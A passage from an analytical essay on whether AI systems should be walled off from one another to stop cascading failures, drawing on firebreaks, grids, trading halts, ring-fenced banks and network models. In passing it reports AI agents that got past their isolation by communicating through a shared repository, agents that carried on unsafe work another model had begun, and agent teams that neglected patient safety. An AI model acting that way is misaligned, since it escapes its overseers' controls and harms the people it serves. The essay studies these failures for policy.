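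The accidental islands of 2003 show how much this balance matters. Cleveland had far too little generation. Automatic equipment cut off about 1,750 megawatts of demand in the area, but the decline continued. Most of New England separated from New York with its supply and demand nearly balanced, and kept its power. Quebec also kept its power, because it exchanges electricity with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links. Much like a gateway, such a link carries an amount that operators set and does not pass on a surge.

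Separation worked well in January 2021, when equipment in a Croatian substation tripped and power lines then tripped too, splitting continental Europe's grid in two. Nobody had planned the split, but both parts kept running, and operators reconnected them after about an hour. It helped that some large industrial customers in France and Italy had agreed in advance to let operators disconnect them in an emergency.

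### Bulkheads in software

In software engineering, a bulkhead divides a program's resources among the services it depends on. Each service gets its own pool of connections, memory or request slots, so a slow service cannot use up all the program's resources.

Suppose the hospital's server can handle 100 requests at once. Some requests go to the bank's payment service and others to the staff rota. The average number of payment requests in progress is

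L = λW,

where λ is the number that arrive per second and W is the time each one takes. If 20 arrive each second and each takes a tenth of a second, two are usually in progress. If the payment service slows down so that each takes 30 seconds, the number climbs towards 600. Payments would take all 100 places in about five seconds, and the rota would stop working although nothing was wrong with it. If payments have a pool of only ten places, the server rejects further payments once those are full and the rota keeps the other 90.

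The price is idle capacity, since a busy rota cannot borrow unused places from payments.

Amazon uses a refinement called shuffle sharding. Suppose a company has eight servers and one customer sends requests that crash every server they reach. If the company divides the servers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to one, the bad customer cuts off service to a quarter of all customers. But eight servers can form 28 pairs. If the company assigns each customer one of these at random, only about 3.6% of customers share both servers with the bad one. Another 43% share one server and can continue on the other if their software retries there.

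This is a very good result for a barrier that costs almost nothing, but it holds only when the trouble comes from one customer's requests. If the company installs a faulty version of its software on all eight servers, every customer has the same problem.

### Trading halts

Circuit breakers in financial markets are trading halts. American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, on the recommendation of a presidential task force. Under the present rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, except near the end of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening and traders time to raise money, but anyone who urgently needs to sell has to wait.

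In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the prices of shares and futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell at a later date) collapsed within minutes. The official American report describes how an automatic mechanism paused trading in the main futures contract for five seconds, after which its price stabilised and began to recover. Many individual shares had no such mechanism and kept falling, and some changed hands for a penny. Regulators responded by introducing halts for individual shares.

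Those halts also caused problems on 24 August 2015, when exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them. Many applied to funds that hold a basket of shares. Because some of the shares were also halted, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth, which made them less willing to buy.

The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. An industry working group reviewed the halts for the Securities and Exchange Commission and concluded in 2021 that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The group included exchanges, which were partly judging their own rules, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without a pause. The halts may have made the falls more orderly, but on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

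China had a much worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and a closure for the day after 7%. Both came into force on the first day of trading. Three days later the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the second threshold closed the market, because the two were so close together. A barrier can cause the behaviour it is meant to stop if people anticipate it.

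### Ring-fenced banks

Ring-fencing legally separates parts of a banking group. It is a closer precedent for the Indian proposal than the trading halts that Sanyal and colleagues discuss, because the separation is always in place. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British commission led by the economist John Vickers recommended separating everyday banking from investment banking, so that trading losses would not endanger household deposits or force the government to rescue the whole group.

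Britain's ring-fencing rules took effect in 2019 for its largest banks. They must keep household and small-business deposits in a separate company with its own board and capital. This company may not do most trading on its own account and must deal with the rest of the group on the same terms as with outsiders. Money can still move between the company and the rest of the group, within limits. The Independent Commission on Banking, which proposed the ring-fence, estimated that its proposals, which also included higher capital requirements, would cost British banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year before tax.

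An independent panel under Keith Skeoch reviewed ring-fencing for the Treasury in 2022. It recommended keeping the regime for the time being but exempting banks with little investment banking. It also concluded that newer powers to wind up a failing bank in an orderly way would increasingly provide the same protection. The panel had no failure of a large ring-fenced bank to examine, so it judged the benefits mostly by reasoning about what ring-fencing should do.

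A fence of this kind would probably not have saved Northern Rock, the British mortgage bank that failed in 2007. It made ordinary home loans, which belong inside the fence, and relied on short-term borrowing that dried up. Two banks on opposite sides of a fence can also lose money at the same time if one has lent to homeowners and the other has bought securities based on home loans.

In March 2023, the Treasury also relaxed the ring-fencing rules for an emergency purchase, when HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank over a weekend. This protected the failing bank's customers, but it means that the strength of the ring-fence depends partly on what ministers decide in a crisis.

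### How well the comparisons fit AI

The software bulkhead applies to AI systems almost unchanged, because they run on ordinary servers and compete for memory and processing time like other programs. However, it does not protect against a wrong answer that arrives on time. The other barriers apply only in part.

| Barrier | What carries over | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firebreak | Limiting the harm an arriving fault can do, and having people ready to respond | Protection by distance, because copied text does not burn out on the way |
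| Ship bulkhead | Deciding how many parts may fail together, and checking the doors | Easy detection, because a wrong output is much harder to notice than water |
| Grid island | Making sure each part can run alone before cutting it off | Calculating the best place to cut, because nobody has a full map of how companies' AI systems depend on one another |
| Trading halt | Giving people time to investigate | A single public measure, such as a share index, that can trigger the halt |
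| Ring-fence | Allowing limited dealings across the wall | Measuring every exposure in the same unit, money |

Fire and water spread by physical contact, and a barrier can block them without inspecting them. An AI failure can spread through any text or data that another system reads, and it may look the same as useful information, as the bank's false card total did.

Removing fuel is a more useful model here than leaving a gap. A fuel break leaves less to burn when a fire arrives. A daily cap on postponed operations at the hospital would similarly limit how many a false warning could postpone, whatever route the warning took. The short warnings that Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their agents also worked on the receiving side.

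Embers can cross a firebreak by flying over the cleared ground. The closest equivalent for AI systems is a file or web page that people carry from one system to another, like the infected documents in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. A partition that blocks only direct links between systems doesn't stop it.

Fire and water also don't look for gaps in a barrier. Human attackers do, and AI agents sometimes do too, like the OpenAI agents that communicated through a shared repository. A wall against such agents has to withstand repeated and varied attempts to get through, so the success rates of fuel breaks are a poor guide to how well it would work. The comparison is fairer for accidental errors like the fraud detector's, which spread without anyone trying to get them through.

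A firebreak does a forest little harm apart from damaging habitats, because the trees on one side do not need anything from the other. AI systems are often useful because they exchange data, so they are more like ships, grids and banks, whose barriers allow some crossings. Ships have doors in their bulkheads, grids have direct-current links, and banks have rules for dealings across the ring-fence. Strict separation would not remove the need to exchange data. If the law cut the feed of card totals, somebody at the power company might well ask the bank for a spreadsheet and paste the numbers in by hand, without any regulator knowing.

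Cutting off an AI system can also shift its work to other systems or to people, much as a cut in a power grid shifts electricity to other lines. The Indian proposal's firebreak analogy leaves out this problem because a firebreak has no equivalent. The grid comparison shows why an operator should check whether each part can cope alone before building a mechanism to separate it.

All of these barriers are weak against common causes, but bank regulators have tried to deal with shared components inside a group. A ring-fenced bank must get regular services such as IT from its own side of the fence, a dedicated service company or an outside supplier, so that they continue if the group's investment bank fails. Several banks may still choose the same outside supplier, and in 2023 Parliament gave regulators separate powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. A similar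 approach in the city would set standards for the AI company that the bank, the power company and the hospital all use, and leave the daily card totals alone.

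## What network models say about compartments and cascades

The records of fires, sinkings and blackouts show how particular barriers performed, but not how many barriers a group of AI systems needs or where to put them. Physicists and economists study such questions with network models, in which points stand for systems and lines for the connections between them. Isolation is the best policy in some models and a poor one in others, mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about what passes along a connection.

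### How many failures one failure causes

In the simplest model, each failed system passes its failure to R others on average. Those pass it to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures, including the first. If R is above 1, each round is on average larger than the last, and the failure can grow until there are no systems left to reach. Epidemiologists use the same number to describe the spread of a disease.

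Suppose each AI system has links to ten others, and a failure has an 8% chance of crossing each link. Each failure then causes R = 0.8 further failures on average, and the expected total is five, counting the first. Cutting half the links lowers R to 0.4 and the total to 1.7. With twelve links, R is 0.96 and the total is 25, and a thirteenth link takes R above the threshold of 1. A few links therefore matter much more near the threshold than far below it. Even with twenty links, where R is 1.6, about a third of failures would die out early by chance.

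Making each link safer lowers R just as well as removing links. If a gateway halves the chance that a failure crosses, R falls by half and every link stays open. However, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which applies this model to AI agents that trade shares, points out that a tenfold drop in that chance does not lower R if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model in its comparison would exceed the threshold once there were more than ten agents.

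A small experiment in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* fits the formula well in the first round of spread. Each of six copies of Grok 4.3 was linked to two, four or five others, depending on the setup, and one copy started with a false claim. That agent passed the claim to an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others, a third of its neighbours each time. More links would not raise R if each agent had a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours, because each neighbour would hear from it less often. A web page or a shared file has no such limit, because extra readers don't reduce how much each reader sees.

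The formula also shows that a wall between two groups is most valuable when an attack would die out in either group alone but can keep spreading by passing between them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example with networked agents and more isolated ones. Each compromised networked agent compromises, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.45 other isolated agents and 0.55 networked ones. Neither group could sustain the spread alone, but the combined R is 1.09. A perfect wall between the groups would lower the highest R to 0.75. The paper's remedy is to weaken the links both within and between groups and remove compromised agents faster, which lowers R to 0.38 without closing any link completely.

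### Dividing a hundred systems into groups

In the worst case, a failure always takes down everything connected to it. Suppose there are 100 AI systems and each has a 1% chance of starting a failure in a given year. If all of them are connected, they all fail if any one of them starts a failure. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the expected loss is about 63 systems a year. In a group of ten, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

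| Arrangement | Expected loss per year | Chance that all 100 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All connected | 63 systems | 63% |
| Ten separate groups of ten | 9.6 systems | About 1 in 16 billion |
| All isolated | 1 system | Practically zero |

Suppose all 100 systems also run on one shared model, which has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year and taking all of them down. This adds at most 0.1 systems to the expected loss in any row of the table. But it raises the chance of total collapse to at least 0.1%, which for the ten groups is about sixteen million times the previous figure. Splitting the groups into isolated systems still reduces the ordinary losses, but it can't bring the chance of total collapse below 0.1%.

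The floor matters more if losing everything at once is much worse than losing the parts separately. A country can probably cope if one of its hundred hospitals loses its scheduling system every year. Losing all hundred on the same day, once in a thousand years, would cause only a tenth as many system failures in the long run, but patients would have nowhere else to go.

The position of the walls matters as much as their number. If the 100 systems form a single chain, nine cuts divide it into ten groups and prevent about 54 losses a year, or six per cut. Cutting the other ninety links, which isolates every system, prevents fewer than nine more. A regulator who knew the layout could therefore get most of the benefit with little of the disruption. But if every system links directly to every other, dividing them into ten groups requires cutting 4,500 links.

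The assumption that failures always spread overstates how much walls usually help. If R is 0.8, each initial failure leads to five in total. The 100 systems together start about one failure a year, so without walls they lose about five systems a year. That is fewer than the ten groups lose in the worst case. A larger problem is that connections can only do harm in this model, so the model will always favor isolation.

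### Neighbours that absorb load

Connections are more useful in the sandpile model, which the physicists Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987. The sand stands for load, such as demand for electricity or requests to a server. Grains land one at a time on random points. A point with three links can hold two grains, and a third makes it topple and send one grain along each link. Its neighbours may then topple too. Each moving grain has a small chance of vanishing, which keeps the network from filling up.

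This model is at the threshold between cascades that die out and cascades that grow. A point with k links is about equally likely to hold any number of grains from zero to k − 1, so a new grain topples it with probability 1/k. When the point topples, it sends out k grains, so each moving grain leads to one more on average, and R is 1. Most cascades are small, but a few topple almost the whole network.

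In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) simulated two such networks of 2,000 points each. Every point had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. They counted a cascade as large if it toppled at least half the points in one network. Raising p from 0.001 to about 0.075 cut the chance of a large cascade in a given network by 70%. At the higher value, about 150 links connected the two networks, compared with 3,000 inside each.

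The links helped because load that would have toppled more points in its own network moved to the other network, which usually absorbed it. Beyond 0.075, large cascades became more common again. The other network could send its own load across more easily, and each new link raised the capacity of the points at its ends, so more load could build up before they toppled.

The best number of links depends on which cascades the operator wants to prevent. Isolation worked best against the smallest ones, which toppled up to about 50 points. For cascades of 100 to 150 points, both isolation and the maximum number of links worked better than an intermediate number. An operator who judged isolation by how often small failures occur would therefore think it was working while the risk of a large one increased.

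The best number of links between two networks may also be different for each. When one network had three internal links per point and the other had four, large cascades were rarest in the smaller-capacity network at a p of about 0.05 and in the larger-capacity one at about 0.3, so no single p was best for both.

The arrangement that is best for each network may be bad for the two together. In *Sandpile Cascades on Interacting Tree-Like Networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2010) found that linked networks more often suffered cascades that were large in both. Links also exposed a network that received no load of its own to larger and more frequent cascades from its neighbour. They advised adding links to protect one network and removing them to prevent a disaster in both.

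This partly supports Sanyal and colleagues, who want to prevent failures of the whole system. But the 2011 simulations suggest that the links themselves were not the main cause of the largest combined cascades. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones instead of adding new links, total capacity stayed the same and the largest combined cascades did not grow significantly.

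For AI systems, the sandpile model fits overload best. If one hospital's scheduling agent has more patients than theatres and can see another hospital's free places, it can send some patients there before either hospital is overwhelmed. If a partition blocks that information, ambulances may still bring the patients to the second hospital, but without warning. The comparison is loose because real hospitals, unlike points in a sandpile, can refuse patients or call in extra staff. Brummitt and colleagues call sandpiles toy models, although in their 2011 paper they found a similar benefit from links using the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States.

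### Networks that cannot work alone

Some systems need one another to function. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) give the example of power stations that depend on computers for control and supply those computers with the electricity they need.

In their model, every point in one network depends on one randomly chosen partner in the other. A point works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. If some power stations fail, the computers that depend on them stop. This cuts other computers off from the main body of their network, so those stop too, along with the power stations that depend on them. The failure can pass back and forth between the two networks many times before it ends.

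Two networks that depend on each other in this way are much more fragile than one. A single random network holds together as long as its points average more than one link each, but the pair needs an average of about 2.45. With an average of four links per point, a single network breaks up only after losing 75% of its points at random, while the pair collapses after losing about 39% of the points in one network.

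Interdependent networks also give less warning before they fail. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) explains that they can collapse abruptly, whereas an isolated network breaks down gradually. In the example with four links, nearly a third of the points still work just before the collapse, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves almost none working.

Highly connected points, or hubs, make a single network more resistant to random failures, because most failures hit less important points. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, however, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off, so networks with more hubs are more fragile for the same average number of links. A cloud provider with excellent backup servers could be similarly fragile if all of them relied on one small service for their addresses.

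A partition would not help in this model, although the model is often cited as a warning against connecting things. A wall between the power stations and their computers would stop both at once. Reducing the need for the connection would help, for example with batteries or manual controls. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) cites work by Parshani, Buldyrev and colleagues in which weaker dependence between the networks turned the abrupt collapse into a gradual one. A hospital whose staff can book operating theatres by hand has weakened its dependence on its scheduling agent in this sense, even if the agent stays connected.

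The model makes strong assumptions. Brummitt and colleagues object that real infrastructure does not pair every point with one random partner, and that the model uses a very specific rule for how points fail. Most AI systems also have some fallback, so we can infer little from the 39% figure about how many of them could fail safely. The back-and-forth mechanism is more likely to apply to AI systems. If a cloud company used an AI agent to manage its servers, and the agent ran on those same servers, an outage could disable the agent meant to repair it.

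### Banks that share small losses and spread large ones

In the financial model of Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, whether connections help depends on the size of the shock. Each of n banks has lent to other banks and borrowed from them. A bank normally earns an amount a and owes v to outsiders such as depositors, who get their money before other banks do. It therefore has a − v to spare. If one bank's earnings fall by more than it can cover, it fails to repay other banks in full, and they may fail in turn. The threshold between small and large shocks is

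ε\* = n(a − v),

which is the spare money of all the banks together.

Suppose twenty banks each have 5 million dollars to spare, so the threshold is 100 million. The table shows how many would fail after a loss at one bank if the banks owe each other large sums and cannot raise money by selling investments.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of 52 million | Loss of 120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to all the others | 1 bank fails | 20 banks fail |
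| Each bank lends to the next one in a ring | 10 banks fail | 20 banks fail |
| Four separate groups of five, with equal lending inside each | 5 banks fail | 5 banks fail |

With the smaller loss, the first bank uses up its 5 million and leaves 47 million unpaid. If it owes this to nineteen banks, each loses about 2.5 million and survives. In the ring, a single bank loses the whole 47 million and passes on 42 million, and the losses continue until ten banks have failed. The separate groups do worse than the fully connected network because each has only 25 million to spare. But with the larger loss, separating the groups saves fifteen banks, and the depositors and other outside creditors of the failed group bear the remaining loss.

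When a common cause hits several banks at once, dense connections become dangerous at smaller shocks, because the threshold for each shock is ε\* divided by the number of banks hit. In the fully connected network, one loss of 52 million brings down a single bank, but two such losses at once exceed the banks' combined spare money and bring down all twenty. This is an argument for some partitions among AI systems that share a model. They cannot prevent the shared fault, but they may protect systems that escaped it from those that did not.

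The banks may not choose the right connections. The working-paper version of *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* finds that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors, but not the rest of the network. Companies that connect AI systems have much the same incentive. The bank in the city might consider how its card totals affect the power company, but it has little reason to consider the effect on the hospital.

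### Firebreaks placed for expected sparks

Someone who can build only a few walls has to guess where failures will start. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied this problem with a simulated forest on a 32-by-32 grid. A spark lands on one square and burns every tree connected to it. A planner who knows where sparks are likely to land arranges the trees and gaps to save as many trees as possible on average.

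The best arrangements have small patches where sparks are common and large patches where they are rare. After an average spark, over 90% of the land is still covered in trees. But these arrangements are fragile in two ways. If sparks land evenly across the forest, they often hit the large patches, and large fires become more common than small ones. And a single tree in a firebreak lets the fire into the next patch. Carlson and Doyle describe this fragility as "hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations".

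The same thing can happen to the 100 AI systems. Suppose a regulator rates ten of them as risky, each with a 5% chance of starting a failure in a year, and ninety as safe, each with a 0.01% chance. If failures always spread, the expected losses depend on the walls and on whether the ratings are right.

| Walls | Loss per year if the ratings are right | Loss per year if the "safe" systems really have a 1% chance |
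|---|---|---|
| Around each of the ten risky systems only | 1.3 systems | 54 systems |
| Also between nine groups of ten safe systems | 0.6 systems | 9.1 systems |

The extra walls look almost pointless if the regulator trusts the ratings. They prevent about 45 losses a year if the ratings are wrong.

In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) found that the simulated forest can have similar protection with little loss of forest on average. They gave extra weight to avoiding the largest fires, which makes the planner divide up large patches even where sparks are unlikely. The average share of the forest that survived fell from 90.4% to 90.0%, or to 88.8% with a much stronger aversion to disaster, and fires no longer destroyed the whole forest. They expected the smaller patches to help too if sparks landed in unexpected places or firebreaks had gaps,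 but did not test this.

The loss is small partly because a firebreak in this model takes up little land. Newman and colleagues note that it could be larger in other models, and it probably would be for AI systems that exchange useful data. Carlson and Doyle say that their forest model does not realistically represent any specific system and has little to do with real forest management. Still, a regulator can have the same problem, because the ratings used to place walls between AI systems are least reliable for failures that nobody expects.

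### Load divides and information copies

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from whether a failure is divided among neighbours or copied to each of them. If a hospital splits forty patients evenly among four others, each receives ten, but if it tells all four the wrong dose for a drug, each receives the whole error. Neighbours can absorb patients, server requests and financial losses because each takes a share, so the sandpile and banking models fit these failures. Wrong data and contagious instructions do not weaken when more systems receive them, so they are closer to the simple model with R.

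The city's cascade spread by copying. If the bank had also sent its false card total to a second power company, that company would have bought too little electricity too, and the first company's forecast would have been no better. Neighbours can help correct wrong information only if they have other evidence and somebody compares the answers. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* calculates that when sources are each right 65% of the time, an agent using a majority vote has to hear from sixteen others to be right 90% of the time. This assumes that the sources' errors are independent, which is far from true of current AI models.

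When one system needs another to do its job, the model of interdependent networks fits better. The hospital's agent pays suppliers through the bank, so a wall between them would cause the interruption the hospital fears unless it has another way to pay. No arrangement of links protects against a fault in the AI model that all three organisations use. The beta-factor model is more suitable for that kind of fault.

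One company can be in several of these situations at once. The bank might want to share server capacity with another bank, screen the data it receives from that bank, and keep a backup for the services it buys. Separate rules for each channel could allow for all three, but a single rule about whether the two banks may be connected cannot.

### What to measure

Incident records could show how serious the copying problem is. If R is below 1, each initial failure affects an average of 1/(1 − R) systems, including the first, so R is one minus the inverse of that average. If a year of reports shows an average of 1.25, R is 0.2, and halving it would reduce the average only to 1.11. If the average is five, R is 0.8, and halving it would prevent two thirds of all failures. Universal separation would be much easier to justify in the second case.

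Companies that see only their own part of a cascade would record it as several unrelated failures, which would make the estimate of R too low. The estimate would be too high if investigators mistook a fault in a shared model for a cascade. Exact failure times would not always distinguish a shared fault from a cascade, so investigators would also need to know which components the systems share and what passed between them. Even a good record may be misleading when R is close to 1, because a few very large cascades then determine the average and a short record may contain none of them.

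Testing how often agents start failures on their own is not enough, because an agent that rarely starts a failure can still readily pass one on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twenty tasks, using four model set-ups. On the normal versions of the tasks, 0 to 5% of runs ended in a harmful action. When the agents instead had to continue unsafe work that another model had begun, 40 to 95% did. The experiment did not measure R, because the researchers inserted the unsafe work themselves and did not follow it from agent to agent.

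The official list of connections may also be wrong. Wu and colleagues examined software for testing AI agents in separate containers, and found that two containers started with one tool's default settings could exchange information over a shared network. A regulator who calculated R from the intended connections would have counted no links between those containers.

The important measurements for overload are spare capacity and how much work moves elsewhere when a system stops. The hospitals could find out by switching off one scheduling agent during a quiet period and counting the patients and requests that reach the others. Testing each operator's isolation plan would reveal dependence by showing what stops without a given supplier. Neither test requires a real disaster, although results from a quiet period may not predict much about a day when several hospitals are already full.

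The standard incident reports that Sanyal and colleagues propose would be a good source of data on cascades between companies if they recorded which systems failed and in what order, what passed between them, and which components they shared. The regulator could then estimate how much a wall would help before ordering one.

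## The argument for separating every system whatever its assessed risk

Sanyal and colleagues would not wait for incident records before building walls. They doubt that anyone can rate an AI system's risk in advance, call their approach "agnostic to risk assessment", and conclude that every system needs a partition. They do not set the argument out step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. AI systems together form a complex adaptive system.
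2. So nobody can say beforehand which system will start a cascade or carry it further.
3. So rules that sort systems by their individual risk miss the danger.
4. Partitions work without any prediction.
5. A government can write and enforce a universal rule.

The criticism of risk ratings is fairly sound, but the argument for replacing them with partitions is much weaker. Systems can sometimes fail together even when they aren't connected, and anyone writing a universal rule would have to make many of the judgements the rule is meant to avoid.

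### Whether AI systems form one complex system

A group of AI systems is complex and adaptive only if its members affect one another and adjust. Sanyal and colleagues' main example, a search algorithm that shapes a face-recognition system, is about how developers build one product. The case for partitions depends on the same mutual adjustment happening among many products with different owners. The city's fraud detector and load forecaster do not obviously adjust to each other, since each runs on a fixed model until somebody changes it. Three fixed programs in a row can do a lot of damage, but an engineer with all three companies' documents could work out how, which isn't possible with a complex adaptive system such as an ant colony.

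Agents fit the description better, because they react to what other agents do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents and people were given the same warning about other drivers and then chose between roads. The agents tended to avoid the less-crowded road, presumably because each expected the others to rush there. In mixed groups with a high share of agents, agents averaged 80 minutes and people averaged 44.

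*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports similar herding. When agents running on one model, Sol, could all see the record of an earlier success, they made the same choice in all 24 trials and completed fewer jobs than they could have. The researchers could predict the average loss across their experiments by assuming that each agent chose independently with the same probabilities.

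So the claim about complexity is reasonable for agents, if not for simple programs such as the fraud detector, but it gives little support to the case for partitions. The drivers affected one another by taking up space on a road, and the agents behaved alike because they had the same model and the same warning, so there were no messages between them for a partition to block.

*Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025) also describes AI as a series of enmeshed complex systems, but it recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions revise their rules as they learn. Sanyal and colleagues also want rules that evolve with the technology, but a permanent wall between every pair of systems is a very rigid rule.

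Complexity also makes the effects of separating systems hard to predict. If small changes can have large and unexpected effects, so could cutting thousands of connections at once. In the 2003 blackout, relays that disconnected undamaged power lines made the collapse spread faster. Sanyal and colleagues might answer that a world with fewer connections is simpler and so easier to predict. This is true of systems that stay apart, but people who need the data will look for another way to get it, which could connect the systems again.

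### What a regulator can know in advance

Nobody could have predicted a month ahead that the bank's fraud detector would fail on the first day of the sale. But the bank and the power company presumably have a contract for the daily card totals, and the power company's engineers know how much weight their forecaster gives those totals. They could have written down that a bad total would lead to a bad forecast without knowing what might cause one. Structural engineers can similarly say which buildings would probably collapse in an earthquake without knowing when the next one will come.

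Financial supervisors already map dependence in this way. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks and insurers keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors use to find the suppliers that much of the sector relies on. For AI, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in a collection from the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure a model's "reach", roughly how widely people use it. A bias matters much more in a model with a hundred million users than in one with a thousand, whatever its cause.

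A regulator could use such a map to decide where walls should go. The number of failures that a wall around one system prevents in a year is roughly

p × n,

where p is the chance that the system starts or passes on a failure that year, and n is the number of other systems that would then fail. Suppose the regulator cannot tell whether p is 0.1% or 1% for any given system. One system processes payments and 500 others depend on it, while another tracks office supplies and has five dependents. Even if the payment system is as safe as possible and the other as risky as possible, a wall around the payment system prevents 0.5 failures a year and a wall around the other 0.05. The difference in reach is larger than the uncertainty about p, so the regulator can rank the two without forecasting anything. This does not work for systems with similar reach. The map therefore shows where the first walls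 should go, but not where to stop.

Any such map will be incomplete. Agents that choose their own tools may make new connections every day, and OpenAI evidently did not expect its isolated agents to find a message board. This is a good reason to add some walls where the map shows no need for them, like the extra firebreaks in the simulated forests, but a weak reason to separate every system. An inspector has to find every connection before confirming that it is closed, so separating every system requires the same map and many more walls.

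### Systems that are safe alone and fail together

The best evidence against rating each system individually comes from experiments in which no single agent was faulty. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to one agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

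No program could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone else would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to give up, and the teams were more willing than the single agents to miss sepsis cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and five or less for the remaining two.

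The second job was to build a news recommender, which had to trade views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others lost 12 to 17. A single agent's good result is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave, and a team's good result on one job may not carry over to another. This supports Sanyal and colleagues' distrust of ratings.

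Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. On the sepsis job, the single agent led the team by an average of 24 points, which fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

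A partition would not have helped, because the failure did not spread from one coder to another. In the basic team, the coders shared a workspace but could not message each other. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone. The safety lead's role gives one agent more access to the others' work, which a partition would restrict.

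The experiment also has limits as evidence against ratings. It used only Claude models, and the nine agents were building a single product. An assessor who tested the finished sepsis program could have discovered how many patients it missed. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rating a model or an agent by itself than against rating a finished product in use.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to the situation in the city, because each agent served a different person. The agents had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, and each request on its own was well within their abilities. The paper compared separate agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in two of the four settings.

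| Task | One coordinator | Separate agents that can exchange messages | Separate agents that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full calendar (share booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 70% | 81% |

In the computing task, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In another setting, personal assistants placed group food orders or booked trips, and one person made a special request. The agent placing the order was nearly always sent the request, but had it in view at checkout in only 47 to 67% of cases. When a software check blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the experimenters reran them without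 the check.

Removing the messages made results much worse on the computing task and the group orders. At the clinic, removing them improved Opus 5's results, perhaps because the agents could still read the same patient notes and calendar and had fewer distractions. A strict partition would also cut off the shared notes and calendar.

Both studies show that agents can be safe alone and do badly together, which the argument for universal separation depends on. But the problems they found were bad coordination and neglected responsibility, not failures spreading from one agent to another. Walls between the agents would have left most of these problems in place and prevented several of the fixes that worked.

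### What the EU's risk classes cover

The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes the four levels of risk in the law that Sanyal and colleagues criticise. The law bans nine practices, such as social scoring. It puts strict duties on high-risk uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure and software that sorts job applications. Systems at the third level must meet transparency rules, and the rest have almost no duties.

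Probably none of the city's three systems would be high-risk. The Act's list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection. The load forecaster only helps the power company decide how much electricity to buy, so it is hard to call a safety component. The list covers emergency triage, but not the booking of planned operations. Three lightly regulated systems could therefore together postpone forty operations, which is the kind of case that worries Sanyal and colleagues.

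The Act does address some systemic risks. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, which made little sense for a model that can both write poems and assess patients. Legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* says that a model presents systemic risks if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the market. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds a computation threshold above which regulators presume that a model presents such risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists risks that include the effects of interaction and tool use, and an event that sets off a "chain reaction" affecting an entire city.

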